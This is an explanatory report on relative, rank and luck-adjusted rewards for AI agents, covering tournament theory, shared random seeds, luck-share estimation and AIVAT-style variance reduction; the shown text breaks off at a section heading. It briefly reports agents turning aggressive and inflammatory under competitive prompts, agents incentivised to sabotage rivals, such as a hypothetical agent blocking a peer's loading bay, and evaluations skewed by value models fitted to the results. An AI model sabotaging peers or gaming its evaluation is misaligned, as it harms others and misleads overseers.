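# Rewarding AI agents for their performance against peers in noisy environments

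## What does it mean to reward an AI agent for beating its peers?

Rewarding an AI agent for beating its peers means making its reward depend on how other agents did at the same job, as well as on its own result. Teachers do this when they grade on a curve, and firms do it when they rank their staff. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) recounts how Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric moved away from relative rankings by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have relied on them more since 2022. When a bad quarter hits everyone, comparing a salesperson with colleagues gives a better measure of their performance than the raw sales figure. Developers of AI agents have the same reason to compare, and much more freedom in how they do it.

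### Agents, policies, rewards and rollouts

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and adapts to the feedback. Most of the agents relevant to this report consist of a large language model and a harness, the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and feeds the results back to it.

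An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action in a given situation. For a language-model agent, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the prompt determine this rule. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final result. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent did, typically from 0 to 1 according to NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for people who train such models. For example, a coding agent that reads a bug report, edits three files and passes the tests has produced one rollout, probably with a reward of 1.

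Reinforcement learning changes a policy to raise its average reward over many rollouts. It uses an average because the same policy rarely earns the same reward every time. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the subject, explains that an agent's environment can change without any action by the agent, and that a policy may choose its actions partly at random. Language models usually choose every word partly at random.

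### Skill and two kinds of luck

Suppose four companies each put an AI agent in charge of a fleet of delivery vans in the same city, and a storm comes in. Each agent's score is the number of parcels its vans deliver that day, and it has three parts:

*score = skill + shared noise + private noise*

An agent's skill is the average score it would get over all the conditions its environment can produce, here all the days the city might have. Shared noise is chance, such as the storm, that moves the scores of all the agents in the comparison together. Private noise is chance that moves only one agent's score, such as a burst water main on one company's best route or an office block that takes forty parcels at a single door. Because skill is defined as the average, both kinds of noise average to zero in the long run, though either can raise or lower a score on any one day.

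Economists have long used sums like this one. In Yildirim's version, a worker's output is talent plus effort plus noise, and the noise may be correlated across workers. The skill term here combines talent and effort. The sum is a simplification, because in it every fleet loses the same number of parcels to the storm, whereas a fleet of cargo bikes would surely lose more than a fleet of vans.

### Four ways to pay for the same day

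An absolute reward depends only on the agent's own score. A relative reward is the agent's score minus some summary of its peers' scores, which in the table below is the average of the other three agents' scores. A rank reward depends only on the agent's place among its peers, for example 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Winner-takes-all is a rank reward that gives all 6 points to first place.

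| Agent | Skill | Storm | Private noise | Score (= absolute reward) | Relative reward | Rank reward | Winner-takes-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −30 | −6 | 64 | +3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 96 | −30 | +4 | 70 | +11 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 90 | −30 | +1 | 61 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 80 | −30 | +2 | 52 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

Without the storm, every score would be 30 higher. The absolute rewards would be 94, 100, 91 and 82, but the three columns to their right would not change, because a loss that all four fleets share cancels out in any comparison between them. Yildirim credits Holmström (1982) with the general result that a peer's output is useful to the extent that it filters out shocks common to the agent and the peer.

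Private noise does not cancel out. Agent A is the most skilled of the four by 4 parcels, but it finishes behind B because B's luck was better by 10 parcels. The effect on A's reward depends heavily on the scheme. Under the absolute reward, A gets 64 to B's 70, a fairly small gap. A gets 3 to B's 11 under the relative reward, 2 to B's 3 under the rank reward, and nothing under winner-takes-all.

Rank rewards also ignore how far apart agents finish, and change only when their order does. If B had delivered 65 parcels instead of 70, its relative reward would have dropped from 11 to 6, while its rank reward would have stayed at 3. If it had delivered two fewer still, 63, it would have lost first place to A and, under winner-takes-all, its whole reward.

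### How a relative score changes behaviour

A score has no effect on an agent until someone uses it in training, in the agent's instructions, or in deciding which agents to keep.

In training, an algorithm uses the score to update the agent's weights. If the four rows of the table were four rollouts by a single model at a single task, instead of the work of four companies' agents, the algorithm would make the choices in rollout B much more likely in future, those in A slightly more likely, and those in D much less likely. This signal is called the advantage, meaning how much better an action or a rollout did than a reference level. One training method, RLOO, computes it the same way as the table. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that RLOO takes the score of each response and subtracts the average score of the other responses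 to the same prompt. The model needs no information about the comparison for this to work.

An agent can also find out its standing from its instructions. This changes only the text the model reads, not its weights, but language models can adapt to text, which van Duijn and colleagues discuss as in-context learning. *neuralFOMO* (2025) isolates the effect of telling a model its standing. A model first picks one of four options from a table of payoffs. It is then told that another model is ahead of it or behind it, by a little or by a lot, and may change its pick. After that, it sees the other model's supposed choice and may change its pick again. Combining the four messages with the four possible choices gives 16 cases for each pairing of models, so the experimenters can separate a reaction to the rival's standing from a reaction to the rival's choice.

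The wording of the instructions can matter a lot. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared ordinary debates between language models with debates in which the prompt explicitly stated that they were competing. The models showed puffery, inflammatory language and aggressiveness under the competitive prompt, but only a little puffery without it. Their weights were the same in both conditions, so a developer who mentions a contest may get competitive behaviour without training for it. The size of the effect may not carry over to later models, since those tested were from 2025 and differed a good deal from one another.

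Selection doesn't require the agent to learn. People or algorithms keep the agents that place well and drop the rest, so the population changes even if no single agent does. People played this role in the contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). Teams regularly looked at the top agents on the public leaderboard and adjusted their own designs to match what seemed to be working. The ranking was noisy, and places shifted so often that several teams decided to aim for consistent results rather than occasional high scores, which changed how their agents behaved.

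A customer who chooses the top agent on a leaderboard is also selecting. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that each entry reflects the harness, tools, stopping rule and resource budget as well as the model. The customer gets all of these together, including the parts that had nothing to do with the win.

### Separate copies and shared markets

The choice among these routes matters mainly because they differ in whether the agents can affect one another. When an algorithm trains a model on groups of its own rollouts, the copies of the model normally run in isolation, so a copy can raise its relative reward only by raising its own score. Agents that trade in the same market or drive on the same road can also raise their relative reward by lowering their peers' scores.

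In the storm example, suppose agent A sent its vans to block the loading bay B uses, and B delivered 61 parcels instead of 70. A's relative reward would double from 3 to 6 and A would move into first place, while the city would get nine fewer parcels. Under an absolute reward, A would gain nothing from blocking B.

Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, ran into a version of this problem. Their agents choose pit stops, tyres and energy use for two simulated cars on one track, and the cars really do affect each other: on the Bahrain circuit, a car that follows another within about 1.35 seconds loses time in its wake. The objective is to finish ahead of the rival, so a reward for winning and nothing else would seem the natural choice. According to Fieni and colleagues, such a reward destabilises training, arrives too rarely to learn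 from, and encourages the agents to concentrate on interfering with each other. (They give this as a reason for their design and do not measure the interference.)

The team instead settled on a mixture of absolute and relative rewards. They built on an older policy, which they had trained with only an absolute reward for minimising race time. They added a relative reward on every lap, so the agent gains the amount by which it leads the rival or loses the amount by which it trails. The agent also gets a fixed bonus if it finishes in front.

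Agents can also compete for places in search results, where one entrant can rise only if another falls. In *RLRF* (2025), agents trained on feedback from a search engine's ranking algorithm competed over many rounds in the same simulated ranking.

Developers can hinder each other too, even if their agents never meet. A few teams in the Concordia contest disguised their agents' names to make it harder for rivals to work out their designs.

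### Where such rewards are in use

Group-relative training, best known through GRPO, is now a standard way to improve the reasoning of language models. Live arenas such as Alpha Arena have language models trade in the same market over the same period and rank them by results. Public leaderboards order agents by benchmark score, and developers tune their agents to these rankings, sometimes too closely. In self-play, an agent trains against earlier versions of itself or against similar agents, and a rating measures each agent's strength.

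Self-play needs a rating because the opponent keeps changing. The same agent collects more reward against a weak opponent than against a strong one, so *ELO Rating System*, a page in Unity's manual for people who train game-playing agents, advises following a rating instead of the reward. An Elo-type rating gives each player a number and predicts a game from the gap between the two players' numbers. The favourite's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), so a player rated 2100 should beat one rated 1800 about 85% of the time. After the game, the winner takes points from the loser, few for a likely win and many for an upset. If two players both start on 1200 and at most 16 points can change hands, the winner finishes on 1208 and the loser on 1192.

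Fieni and colleagues use Elo ratings both to choose training opponents and to rank the finished agents. A policy joins the pool of opponents once its rating is 10 points above the best so far, and only the top-rated ones race. Their best agent finished with a rating of 1970, and the next three finished between 914 and 970. They rank by rating because reward alone can mislead, since a slow agent may beat a faster one by starting from a better position. But luck still affects the ratings after any single race, because for a given pair of ratings, a win changes them by the same amount whether it came from speed or a good start. It takes many races from varied starting positions to tell the two apart.

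## When does comparison with peers remove luck from a score?

Comparison with peers removes luck from an agent's score when the agents' shared noise has a large variance relative to their private noise, or when there are enough peers for their private noise to average out. Subtracting the peers' average score removes the shared noise, but it also adds whatever private noise remains in that average.

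### The variance condition

The variance of a number is its average squared distance from its mean. C is the variance of the shared noise, and E is the variance of each agent's private noise. In the delivery example, C = 100 would mean that the weather typically moves every fleet's score by about 10 parcels, and E = 25 would mean that private luck typically moves each score by about 5. We assume that there are n agents with fixed skills and that all the sources of noise are independent.

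An absolute score contains both kinds of noise. The variances of independent quantities add up, so its total noise is C + E.

Now subtract the average of the other n − 1 scores. The shared noise cancels, and the agent's own private noise, E, stays. The peers' average also carries private noise, but good and bad luck partly offset each other in an average, so its variance is only E/(n − 1). Subtracting a random quantity adds as much variance as adding it would, which gives the relative reward a total noise of

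*E + E/(n − 1) = E·n/(n − 1)*

One more parcel of skill raises either reward by exactly one parcel, so it is fair to compare the two totals directly. The relative reward is less noisy if

*C > E/(n − 1)*

With C = 100, E = 25 and five agents, the noise falls from 125 to 31.25. With C = 1, E = 25 and two agents, it rises from 26 to 50, because subtracting the rival's score removes only 1 unit of shared noise and adds 25 units from the rival's luck.

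More peers make the condition easier to meet. C has to exceed E with two agents, a quarter of E with five, and a hundredth of E with 101. But adding peers can't reduce the noise below E, because their scores contain no information about the agent's private luck.

### How much of the peers' average to subtract

A designer can also subtract only a fraction of the peers' average. If the fraction is w, the noise that remains is

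*(1 − w)²·C + E + w²·E/(n − 1)*

As w rises from 0 to 1, the first term shrinks and the last one grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

*w = C / (C + E/(n − 1))*

The peers' average score is an imperfect measure of the luck that all the agents share. With n agents, its variance is C + E/(n − 1), where C is the variance of the shared luck and E is the variance of each agent's individual luck. The best weight to give the peers' average when adjusting an agent's score is C / (C + E/(n − 1)), the fraction of that variance that comes from shared luck.

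| Case | Noise, absolute score | Noise, full subtraction | Best weight | Noise at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 100, E = 25, n = 5 | 125 | 31.25 | 0.94 | 30.88 |
| C = 1, E = 25, n = 2 | 26 | 50 | 0.04 | 25.96 |

In the first case, full subtraction is close to the best weight and works almost as well. In the second, the peer's score is nearly useless but does no harm at the right weight. To find that weight, a designer needs estimates of C and E, which can come from repeated runs. If skills are fixed, the covariance between two agents' scores over many days estimates C, and the rest of each score's variance estimates E.

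These subtractions don't change how agents rank on a given day, but they matter when someone compares results from different days or uses the rewards to train a model.

### The informativeness principle

Economists reached similar conclusions by asking how an employer should pay a worker whose effort the employer can't see. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considers an employer who observes the worker's output and could also base pay on a second signal. He proves that the second signal can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort beyond what the output already provides, a result known as the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal can have some value if it costs nothing to obtain and use.

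His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns come from a component the repairman can't control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control.

Like the report on the failed component, a peer's score is evidence about the conditions the agent faced, though not direct evidence about the agent. Holmström (2016) uses this point in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, to answer an objection from accounting, where a common rule is that people's pay should depend only on things they can control. That rule would exclude colleagues' results, which a worker doesn't control. But a worker's own output already depends on outside events, and anything correlated with those events can help to filter them out.

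The best weight fits this principle. It is above zero whenever C is, so a peer who shares any noise with the agent has some value. Full subtraction can still do harm, as it did in the two-agent case, because it restricts the designer to w = 1. Holmström's 1979 paper notes that if an employer restricts itself in advance to a narrow class of contracts, an informative signal may not improve any of them.

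*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) extends the analysis to many workers and concludes that competition between them is useful only for extracting information. It also shows that when one shock affects everyone, the group's average output can hold all the available information about that shock, so pay need only depend on a worker's own output and the average. This result supports subtracting an average rather than using every peer's score in a more elaborate formula.

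### Prizes for rank and the importance of near ties

A rank reward also removes shared noise, but it creates incentives differently. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models two equally able workers who compete for a larger and a smaller prize. Each worker chooses how much to invest in skill, at a cost, and output depends on that investment and on luck. The worker with the higher output wins the larger prize, whatever the margin.

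Extra effort pays off only if it changes who wins, which requires that the two workers would otherwise have finished almost level. Each worker therefore adds effort until

*marginal cost of effort = prize gap × density of near ties*

One more unit of output raises a worker's chance of winning by roughly the density of near ties. If each worker's private luck follows a bell curve with variance E, the density for equal workers is 1/(2√(πE)). For E = 25 this is about 0.056, so one more parcel raises the chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points. With a prize gap of $100, that is worth about $5.60 to the worker. If E rose to 100, the density would halve, and the employer would have to double the gap to get the same effort. Both workers put in equal effort, so luck alone decides the winner, but the prize still makes both of them work harder.

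Lazear and Rosen point out that a shock common to both workers cancels out when they are compared by rank. The noise in the comparison then has variance 2E, where E is the variance of each worker's own luck. If the employer pays for each unit of output instead, the variance is C + E, where C is the variance of the common shock. The contest is therefore less noisy when C exceeds E, which is the variance condition with n = 2. Lazear and Rosen also consider a bonus for beating a fixed standard. Without shared noise, this is better than a contest because the standard adds no noise, leaving only E. But when conditions change for the whole firm, an employer can't tell whether a worker missed the standard because of idleness or a bad year.

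Near ties become rare when the contestants differ in skill. In the storm example, fleets A and D have skills of 100 and 80. If E is 25, one more parcel changes either fleet's chance of winning by only about 0.1 percentage points, so neither has much reason to try harder. Giving the weaker side a head start makes close finishes more likely again. Lazear and Rosen calculate that, in a competitive labour market where abilities don't differ greatly, the head start would settle at half the gap in ability.

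The density also depends on the shape of the private noise, which a designer may not know. Drugov and Ryvkin look for prize schedules that protect effort in that case (*Robust Tournaments*, 2026).

### When tournaments beat individual contracts

Lazear and Rosen compared tournaments mainly with simple pay per unit of output. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) compare the best possible tournament with a stronger alternative, the best possible individual contract, in which pay can depend in any way on the worker's own output but on nothing else. They assume that workers are identical and dislike risk, and that a shock adds the same amount to everyone's output.

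If there is no shared shock, an individual contract is better than a tournament. The proof is to replace any tournament with a contract that gives a worker, for each level of output, the average benefit the tournament would have given someone with that output. The incentive to work is the same, but the rivals' luck no longer affects anybody's pay, so the employer doesn't have to compensate the workers for that risk.

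If the shared shock varies widely enough, a tournament does at least as well as the best individual contract. Output is then such a poor measure of effort that the best individual contract is a flat wage, which gives no incentive to work, while the tournament is unaffected. With enough workers, an employer using a tournament does about as well as one who can observe the shock directly, because a worker's rank in a large group is a very accurate measure of output net of the shock.

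The variance condition has the same pattern. It fails if C = 0, holds if C is large enough, and holds for any C above zero if n is large enough. (The match is loose, since the condition concerns margins between scores and Green and Stokey's results concern ranks.)

Green and Stokey describe tournaments as a rather inefficient use of the available information and don't claim that they are the best of all schemes. They defend tournaments on practical grounds. An employer can often rank workers more easily than it can measure their output, and the best tournament doesn't depend on how the shared shock is distributed, which helps when conditions keep changing.

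### What carries over to AI agents

In the models above, noise is costly because workers dislike risk, so employers have to pay more on average when pay depends partly on luck. When workers don't mind risk, Lazear and Rosen find that contests and pay per unit of output lead to the same effort. A language model doesn't need its reward to cover living expenses, and the usual training methods don't assume that it finds effort unpleasant, so this part of the theory doesn't transfer directly.

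When a model is trained on its score, luck adds noise to the learning signal. If good weather produces a high reward, the training algorithm reinforces whatever the agent happened to do that day. These mistakes average out over many rollouts, but the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to the variance of the reward. In the first case from the table, estimating a policy's average reward with a typical error of one parcel takes 125 days of absolute scores but about 31 days of relative scores. In the second case, using relative scores increases the number of days needed from 26 to 50.

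Subtracting the peers' average score doesn't change which choices are best on average, as long as the agent can't affect its peers' scores. The training method RLOO always gives that average a weight of 1. In RLOO, the prompt's difficulty corresponds to the storm because it is the same for every response in the group.

The informativeness principle carries over to AI agents better than the rest of the theory because it is essentially about inference. Holmström remarks in his lecture that the best contract looks as if the employer were inferring from the output whether the worker had tried, which is odd because the employer in the model already knows what the worker will do. A developer of AI agents doesn't know how skilled they are, so the developer really does have to infer it from their output.

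Near ties matter in training too. An agent that always finishes last gets the same rank reward every time, so the reward provides no information about which of the agent's choices were better.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The variance condition depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail: all the agents face the same shock, the shock moves their scores equally, and their skills stay fixed.

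Comparison with peers can add noise to a score when the peers face different conditions. Suppose the four peers in the first case all work in another city with independent weather. Subtracting their average score no longer removes the effect of the agent's storm, and it adds the effect of the other city's weather. The noise rises from 125 to 231.25, whereas a properly matched group would have reduced it to 31.25. If the weather in the two cities is correlated, full subtraction reduces the noise in this case only when the correlation is above about 0.53. The same problem can arise between agents in the same place, for example if a developer tests one coding agent on a quiet afternoon and its peers during an outage of a service they all need.

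**Agents may react to the same event with different strength.** A storm might reduce the average van fleet's deliveries by 30 parcels and a cargo bike fleet's by 60. Subtracting the vans' average would then remove only half of the bikes' loss. In the first case, an agent with twice its peers' sensitivity would still see its noise fall from 425 to 131.25. For an agent that delivers through tunnels and isn't affected by the weather, the noise would rise from 25 to 131.25, because the subtraction corrects for a storm that didn't affect it. That agent would look good in bad weather and poor in good weather without having changed anything. Multiplying the best weight by the agent's sensitivity relative to its peers corrects this, giving a weight of 1.88 for the bikes and 0 for the tunnel agent.

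Estimating the sensitivity can be difficult when the agent partly chooses it. A dispatcher that routes its vans around flooded streets loses fewer parcels to a storm, so a designer who removed the storm losses from the score would also remove some of the skill the reward was supposed to measure. Holmström similarly argues that fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would usually be a mistake, because it would distort their investment decisions, which should depend on the price of oil.

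**A peer pool whose skill changes.** If the peers improve by 10 parcels, an agent's relative reward drops by 10, just as if the agent had got worse by 10. A pool's skill can also change at random. Suppose the four peers in the first case are drawn anew each day from a population whose skills have a variance of 100. Their average skill then has a variance of 25, which raises the variance of the noise in the relative reward from 31.25 to 56.25. This is still well below the absolute score's 125, but almost half of the 56.25 comes from the random draw of peers.

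Steady improvement is harder to handle because more data doesn't average it out. The relative rewards in the storm example (+3, +11, −1 and −13) add up to zero, and they would however good the four fleets became. A developer who watches only relative rewards therefore can't tell whether the whole group is improving. One way to find out is to keep an old agent in the pool, with its weights, prompt and tools frozen, and measure the others against it.

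### Making noise shared on purpose

In a simulation, a designer can give every agent the same luck. Simulated chance normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. If each agent runs in its own copy of the simulated city with the same seed, they all face the same storm, traffic and orders. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers.

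Suppose the simulated city contributes 100 to the variance in a single run's reward and the agent's random choice of words contributes 25. The city's luck share, the fraction of the variance in reward that its chance events explain, is then 80%. If each of five agents gets its own seed, they share no luck, so C is 0 and E is 125. A relative reward then has a noise of 156.25, more than the 125 without comparison. If all five share one seed, C is 100 and E is 25, and the noise is 31.25. Sharing the seed cuts the noise to a fifth and requires no extra rollouts.

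The technique can turn private noise into shared noise. A burst water main on one company's best route in the real city is bad luck for that company. But if five agents each work in their own copy of a simulated city, the same main bursts in all five copies and hurts every agent that planned to use that street.

Giving every agent the same seed doesn't always expose them to the same chance events. If the simulator draws a new random number each time an agent acts, an agent that makes one extra phone call shifts the rest of the sequence and faces different traffic from its peers. To prevent this, the designer can fix the noise schedule, meaning the full set of chance events for the episode, before any agent starts. The storm then begins at two o'clock and a particular customer is out all day, whatever the agents do. Rollouts that share a schedule are called paired rollouts, and developers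 can use them in training and testing.

Peers do not share the randomness in an agent's own choices, so comparing their scores does not remove it. Giving two language models the same random seed for choosing words does little to align their luck, because the same random number can select a different word in each model, after which their texts diverge.

A single schedule also covers only one day. An agent that is good in storms will beat its peers every time on a stormy schedule, and repeating that schedule will make the result look more certain without making it more representative. Developers who reuse a few schedules also risk training agents that have learned those particular days. It is safer to give all the agents the same schedule within a round and draw a new one for the next round. A live market can't be replayed from a seed, so the best substitute is to have the agents trade at the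 same time, with the same starting money and information.

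## How can luck be separated from skill in one agent's results?

An evaluator can separate luck from skill in one agent's results by running the agent repeatedly under the same conditions, subtracting the effect of chance events whose odds are known, or estimating how much each choice and each chance event changed the agent's expected score. None of these methods requires peers, but each requires a simulator that can repeat its chance events, a way to value those events, or a model of how the environment responds to the agent.

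### Replaying the same conditions

Suppose a developer wants to know why a delivery agent's score varies so much between simulated days. The developer draws K noise schedules, each fixing the weather, traffic and orders for one day, and runs the agent M times on each. Scores on the same schedule differ only because the agent makes some choices at random. Average scores vary between schedules mainly because some days are easier than others.

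The variance among runs on one schedule, averaged over all the schedules, is the within-schedule variance. The variance of the K schedule averages is a slight overestimate of the schedules' own effect, because an average of M runs still contains some of the agent's private noise. The developer therefore subtracts that part:

*between-schedule variance = variance of the schedule averages − within-schedule variance / M*

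The luck share is the between-schedule variance divided by the sum of the between-schedule and within-schedule variances. Suppose K = M = 8, runs on the same schedule have a variance of 9, and the eight schedule averages have a variance of 17.125. The between-schedule variance is then 17.125 − 9/8 = 16, the total is 16 + 9 = 25, and the luck share is 16/25 = 0.64.

The luck share determines how much a comparison gains from shared schedules. The difference between two runs on independent schedules has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50. If the two runs share a schedule, the environment's part cancels, leaving a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. A comparison on independent schedules therefore needs 50/18, or about 2.8, times as many trials for the same precision. In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 − luck share).

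The multiplier doesn't apply to measuring the agent's own average score, and reusing a schedule is an inefficient way to measure it. Eight runs on one schedule estimate the average only about as precisely as 1.5 runs on separate schedules, because all eight have the same weather. In the 8-by-8 design, the overall average has a variance of 16/8 + 9/64 = 2.14, while 64 runs on 64 different schedules would reduce it to 0.39. Reusing schedules to measure the luck share therefore gives the developer a less precise estimate of skill.

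In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) used the 8-by-8 design on a small language model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office. The agent had thirteen tools, and each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary failure or an out-of-date reading. Across six training runs, the average luck share over 16 tasks was between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start and between 0.44 and 0.53 after 100 steps. Sakib chose the mixture of faults to produce an appreciable luck share, so these figures are weak evidence of how much luck there is in ordinary office work.

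Sakib ties each random draw to an event instead of to its place in a sequence, so that a schedule stays aligned between runs that take different actions. For example, the second attempt to read a particular customer's record gets the same draw in every run on that schedule, whatever the agent did beforehand and however it words the request.

The estimate can still be wrong. When schedules have little effect, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance, which Sakib sets to zero. This raises the average estimate, by about 0.03 in an 8-by-8 design where the schedules have no effect. Randomness outside the simulator's control, such as delays in an external service, is a bigger worry. It varies between runs on the same schedule, so it inflates the within-schedule variance and makes the estimated luck share too low.

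### What the remaining variance contains

The remaining 9 units of variance come from the agent's own random choices and from the way those choices interact with the schedule. This variance isn't skill, because skill is an average, and for an agent whose weights and prompt stay fixed it is a single number with no variance. Sakib points out that an agent may or may not survive the same fault depending on what it does. If one run happens to check the flood map on a stormy day and another doesn't, their scores will be far apart, and the whole gap counts as within-schedule variance even though there would be no gap without the storm.

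The between-schedule variance isn't pure luck either, since a dispatcher that routes around floods reduces it through skill.

The luck share can also rise because the agent has become steadier. If training cut the within-schedule variance from 9 to 4 and left the other 16 units of variance unchanged, the luck share would rise from 0.64 to 0.80. A similar drop may explain the rise that Sakib measured during training, but the luck share alone can't show whether it does.

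### Subtracting luck that can be measured

A poker match against a person happens only once, so nobody can replay it. The evaluator does know which cards came up and how likely they were, however, and can use a control variate, which is a second quantity that moves with the score and whose true average is known:

*adjusted score = score − c × (control variate − its true average)*

For any fixed c, the adjustment doesn't change the average score, because the bracket averages zero. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the standard result that the best c is the covariance of the score and the control variate divided by the variance of the control variate. With this c, a fraction 1 − r² of the score's variance remains, where r is the correlation between the score and the control variate. A weather index with a correlation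 of 0.8 to the delivery agent's score would reduce the score's variance from 25 to 9, as much as replay can remove at a luck share of 0.64. An index with a correlation of 0.5 would leave a variance of 18.75.

The same formula for c gives the best weight for the peers' average score when that average is used as the control variate. But nobody knows the peers' true average, so subtracting their score also subtracts their skill. Financial analysts do something similar when they subtract the return explained by exposure to the market and look for alpha in the rest.

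### Luck-adjusted poker scores

Much of this work comes from poker, where luck has a large effect and the odds of every card are known. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes an 80,000-hand match in which the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets.) Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

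To adjust for the cards, an evaluator needs a value model, which estimates how many chips a situation is worth. Suppose a player is equally likely to get a strong hand or a weak one, and the model's estimates for them are +10 and −10 chips. If the player wins 12 chips with the strong hand, the adjusted score is 12 − 10 = 2. If the player loses 7 with the weak hand, the adjusted score is −7 + 10 = 3. The two corrections cancel on average, even if the model is badly wrong about what the hands are worth. A poor model leaves more noise in the score or even adds some, but it doesn't favour either player in the long run.

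An older method, MIVAT, corrects only for chance events such as the deal of the cards. Good poker players also randomise their actions, so AIVAT adds a correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It also averages over the private cards such a player could have held, keeping the opponent's play the same.

Burch and colleagues tested both methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. MIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the score by 18% and AIVAT by 68%. Because the number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, AIVAT needed only about a tenth as many as the uncorrected score. The gain depends on the value model. In a much smaller game, AIVAT removed at least 99.8% of the standard deviation when the model matched the way both sides played, but only 48% to 75% when one side called or raised at random.

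This kind of adjustment can reverse the apparent result. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five humans at a time. According to figures Kim and Sandholm collect, it lost 0.070 big blinds per hand in actual chips, with a standard error of 0.088. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 0.048, with a standard error of 0.025. The raw score was too noisy to show whether Pluribus was better or worse than its opponents.

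AIVAT has since become useful for evaluating language models, because each hand they play costs money. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), agents play against a strong poker program, and the results include separate estimates of their luck with the cards and with the program's actions. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates that this benchmark's version of AIVAT makes 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 unadjusted ones. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, evaluating one agent then costs $350 to $1,500 instead of at least $10,500.

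Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, found an even larger gain, a median 54-fold reduction in variance across 15 language-model agents and 71,439 hands. The paper is mainly about when to stop playing. An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval, and stops as soon as it favours one agent, is more likely to mistake luck for skill. In a simulated leaderboard with no real differences between agents, this method produced false winners 61% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed so that, with 95% probability, they all contain the true value.

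Unadjusted scores needed a median of 74 times as many hands as adjusted ones to reach a precision of one big blind per hand. This result uses a confidence sequence whose guarantee is approximate and improves with more hands. With a version that can give an exact guarantee, the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.37. The exact version requires a limit B on the size of any adjusted payoff, and its margin of error after t hands is at least 4B × ln(40)/t. If B were 100 big blinds, a precision of one big blind would take at least 1,476 hands, however small the actual variance.

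### When the value model has seen the results

AIVAT is guaranteed to be right on average with any value model only if the model isn't fitted to the results it will adjust. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this with the Pluribus hands. For each of the 14 players, they fitted one value model that made the player look like a highly significant winner and another that made the player look like a highly significant loser on the same hands.

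An evaluator can also cause this problem by accident. When Kim and Sandholm fitted a model only to minimize the variance, every player appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. Players at a table win money only from each other, so they can't all come out ahead, and poker players consider even a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate. Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators should finalize the value model before they see the data. Li, Chen and Huang let it keep learning during a match, as long as it uses only earlier hands to adjust the current one.

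Even an honestly trained value model can be unreliable in situations it has rarely seen, so Kim and Sandholm tried giving less weight to hands whose adjustment was uncertain. They report that this reduced the number of hands needed by 43% compared with the same value model without the weights, but that unweighted model was noisier than the raw chip counts. Compared with the raw counts, the weighted version lowered the standard error from 0.088 to 0.075, which corresponds to about 27% fewer hands. The weights can also introduce bias if they are related to the results.

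### Baselines that take in the weather

The same idea can improve the signal an agent learns from. Training algorithms commonly subtract a baseline from the agent's return (its total reward from some point onwards). The usual baseline is the average return from the current situation. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) argues that this is a poor choice when outside events strongly affect the return, and proposes a baseline that also takes into account the outside events that followed.

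In the storm example, fleet B had a skill of 96 and delivered 70 parcels. An ordinary baseline of 96 gives it a score of −26, so training would discourage whatever it did that day. Accounting for the storm lowers the baseline to 66 and raises the score to +4.

The agent couldn't have known about the storm when it made its plan, but that doesn't matter, because the algorithm computes the baseline after the episode and the agent never sees it. Mao and colleagues prove that such a baseline leaves the average direction of learning unchanged if the outside events don't depend on the agent's actions. For a given sequence of events, the baseline b is then the same number whichever action the agent picks. The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1, so any increase in one comes out of the others, and b has no net effect:

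*Σ b × (change in the probability of each action) = b × 0 = 0*

Mao and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that sends incoming jobs to one of two servers. The best policy is to choose the shorter queue, but an agent trained with the ordinary baseline struggled to learn it. A burst of large jobs makes the queues long whatever the agent does. The new baseline reduced the variance of the learning signal by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%.

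To learn what return to expect under a particular sequence of events, Mao and colleagues repeat the sequence several times, either in a simulator or from recorded data. Sakib's paired rollouts give much the same baseline more simply, because the average score of several rollouts on one schedule estimates the agent's expected score on that schedule without a separate value model. This does not establish that the method improves training.

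A baseline of this kind is misleading when it includes events that the agent influences. If the agent's late deliveries drive customers away, orders fall, and a baseline that includes the number of orders will predict fewer parcels, so the agent won't be penalized for losing those customers.

### Splitting one run into choices and chance

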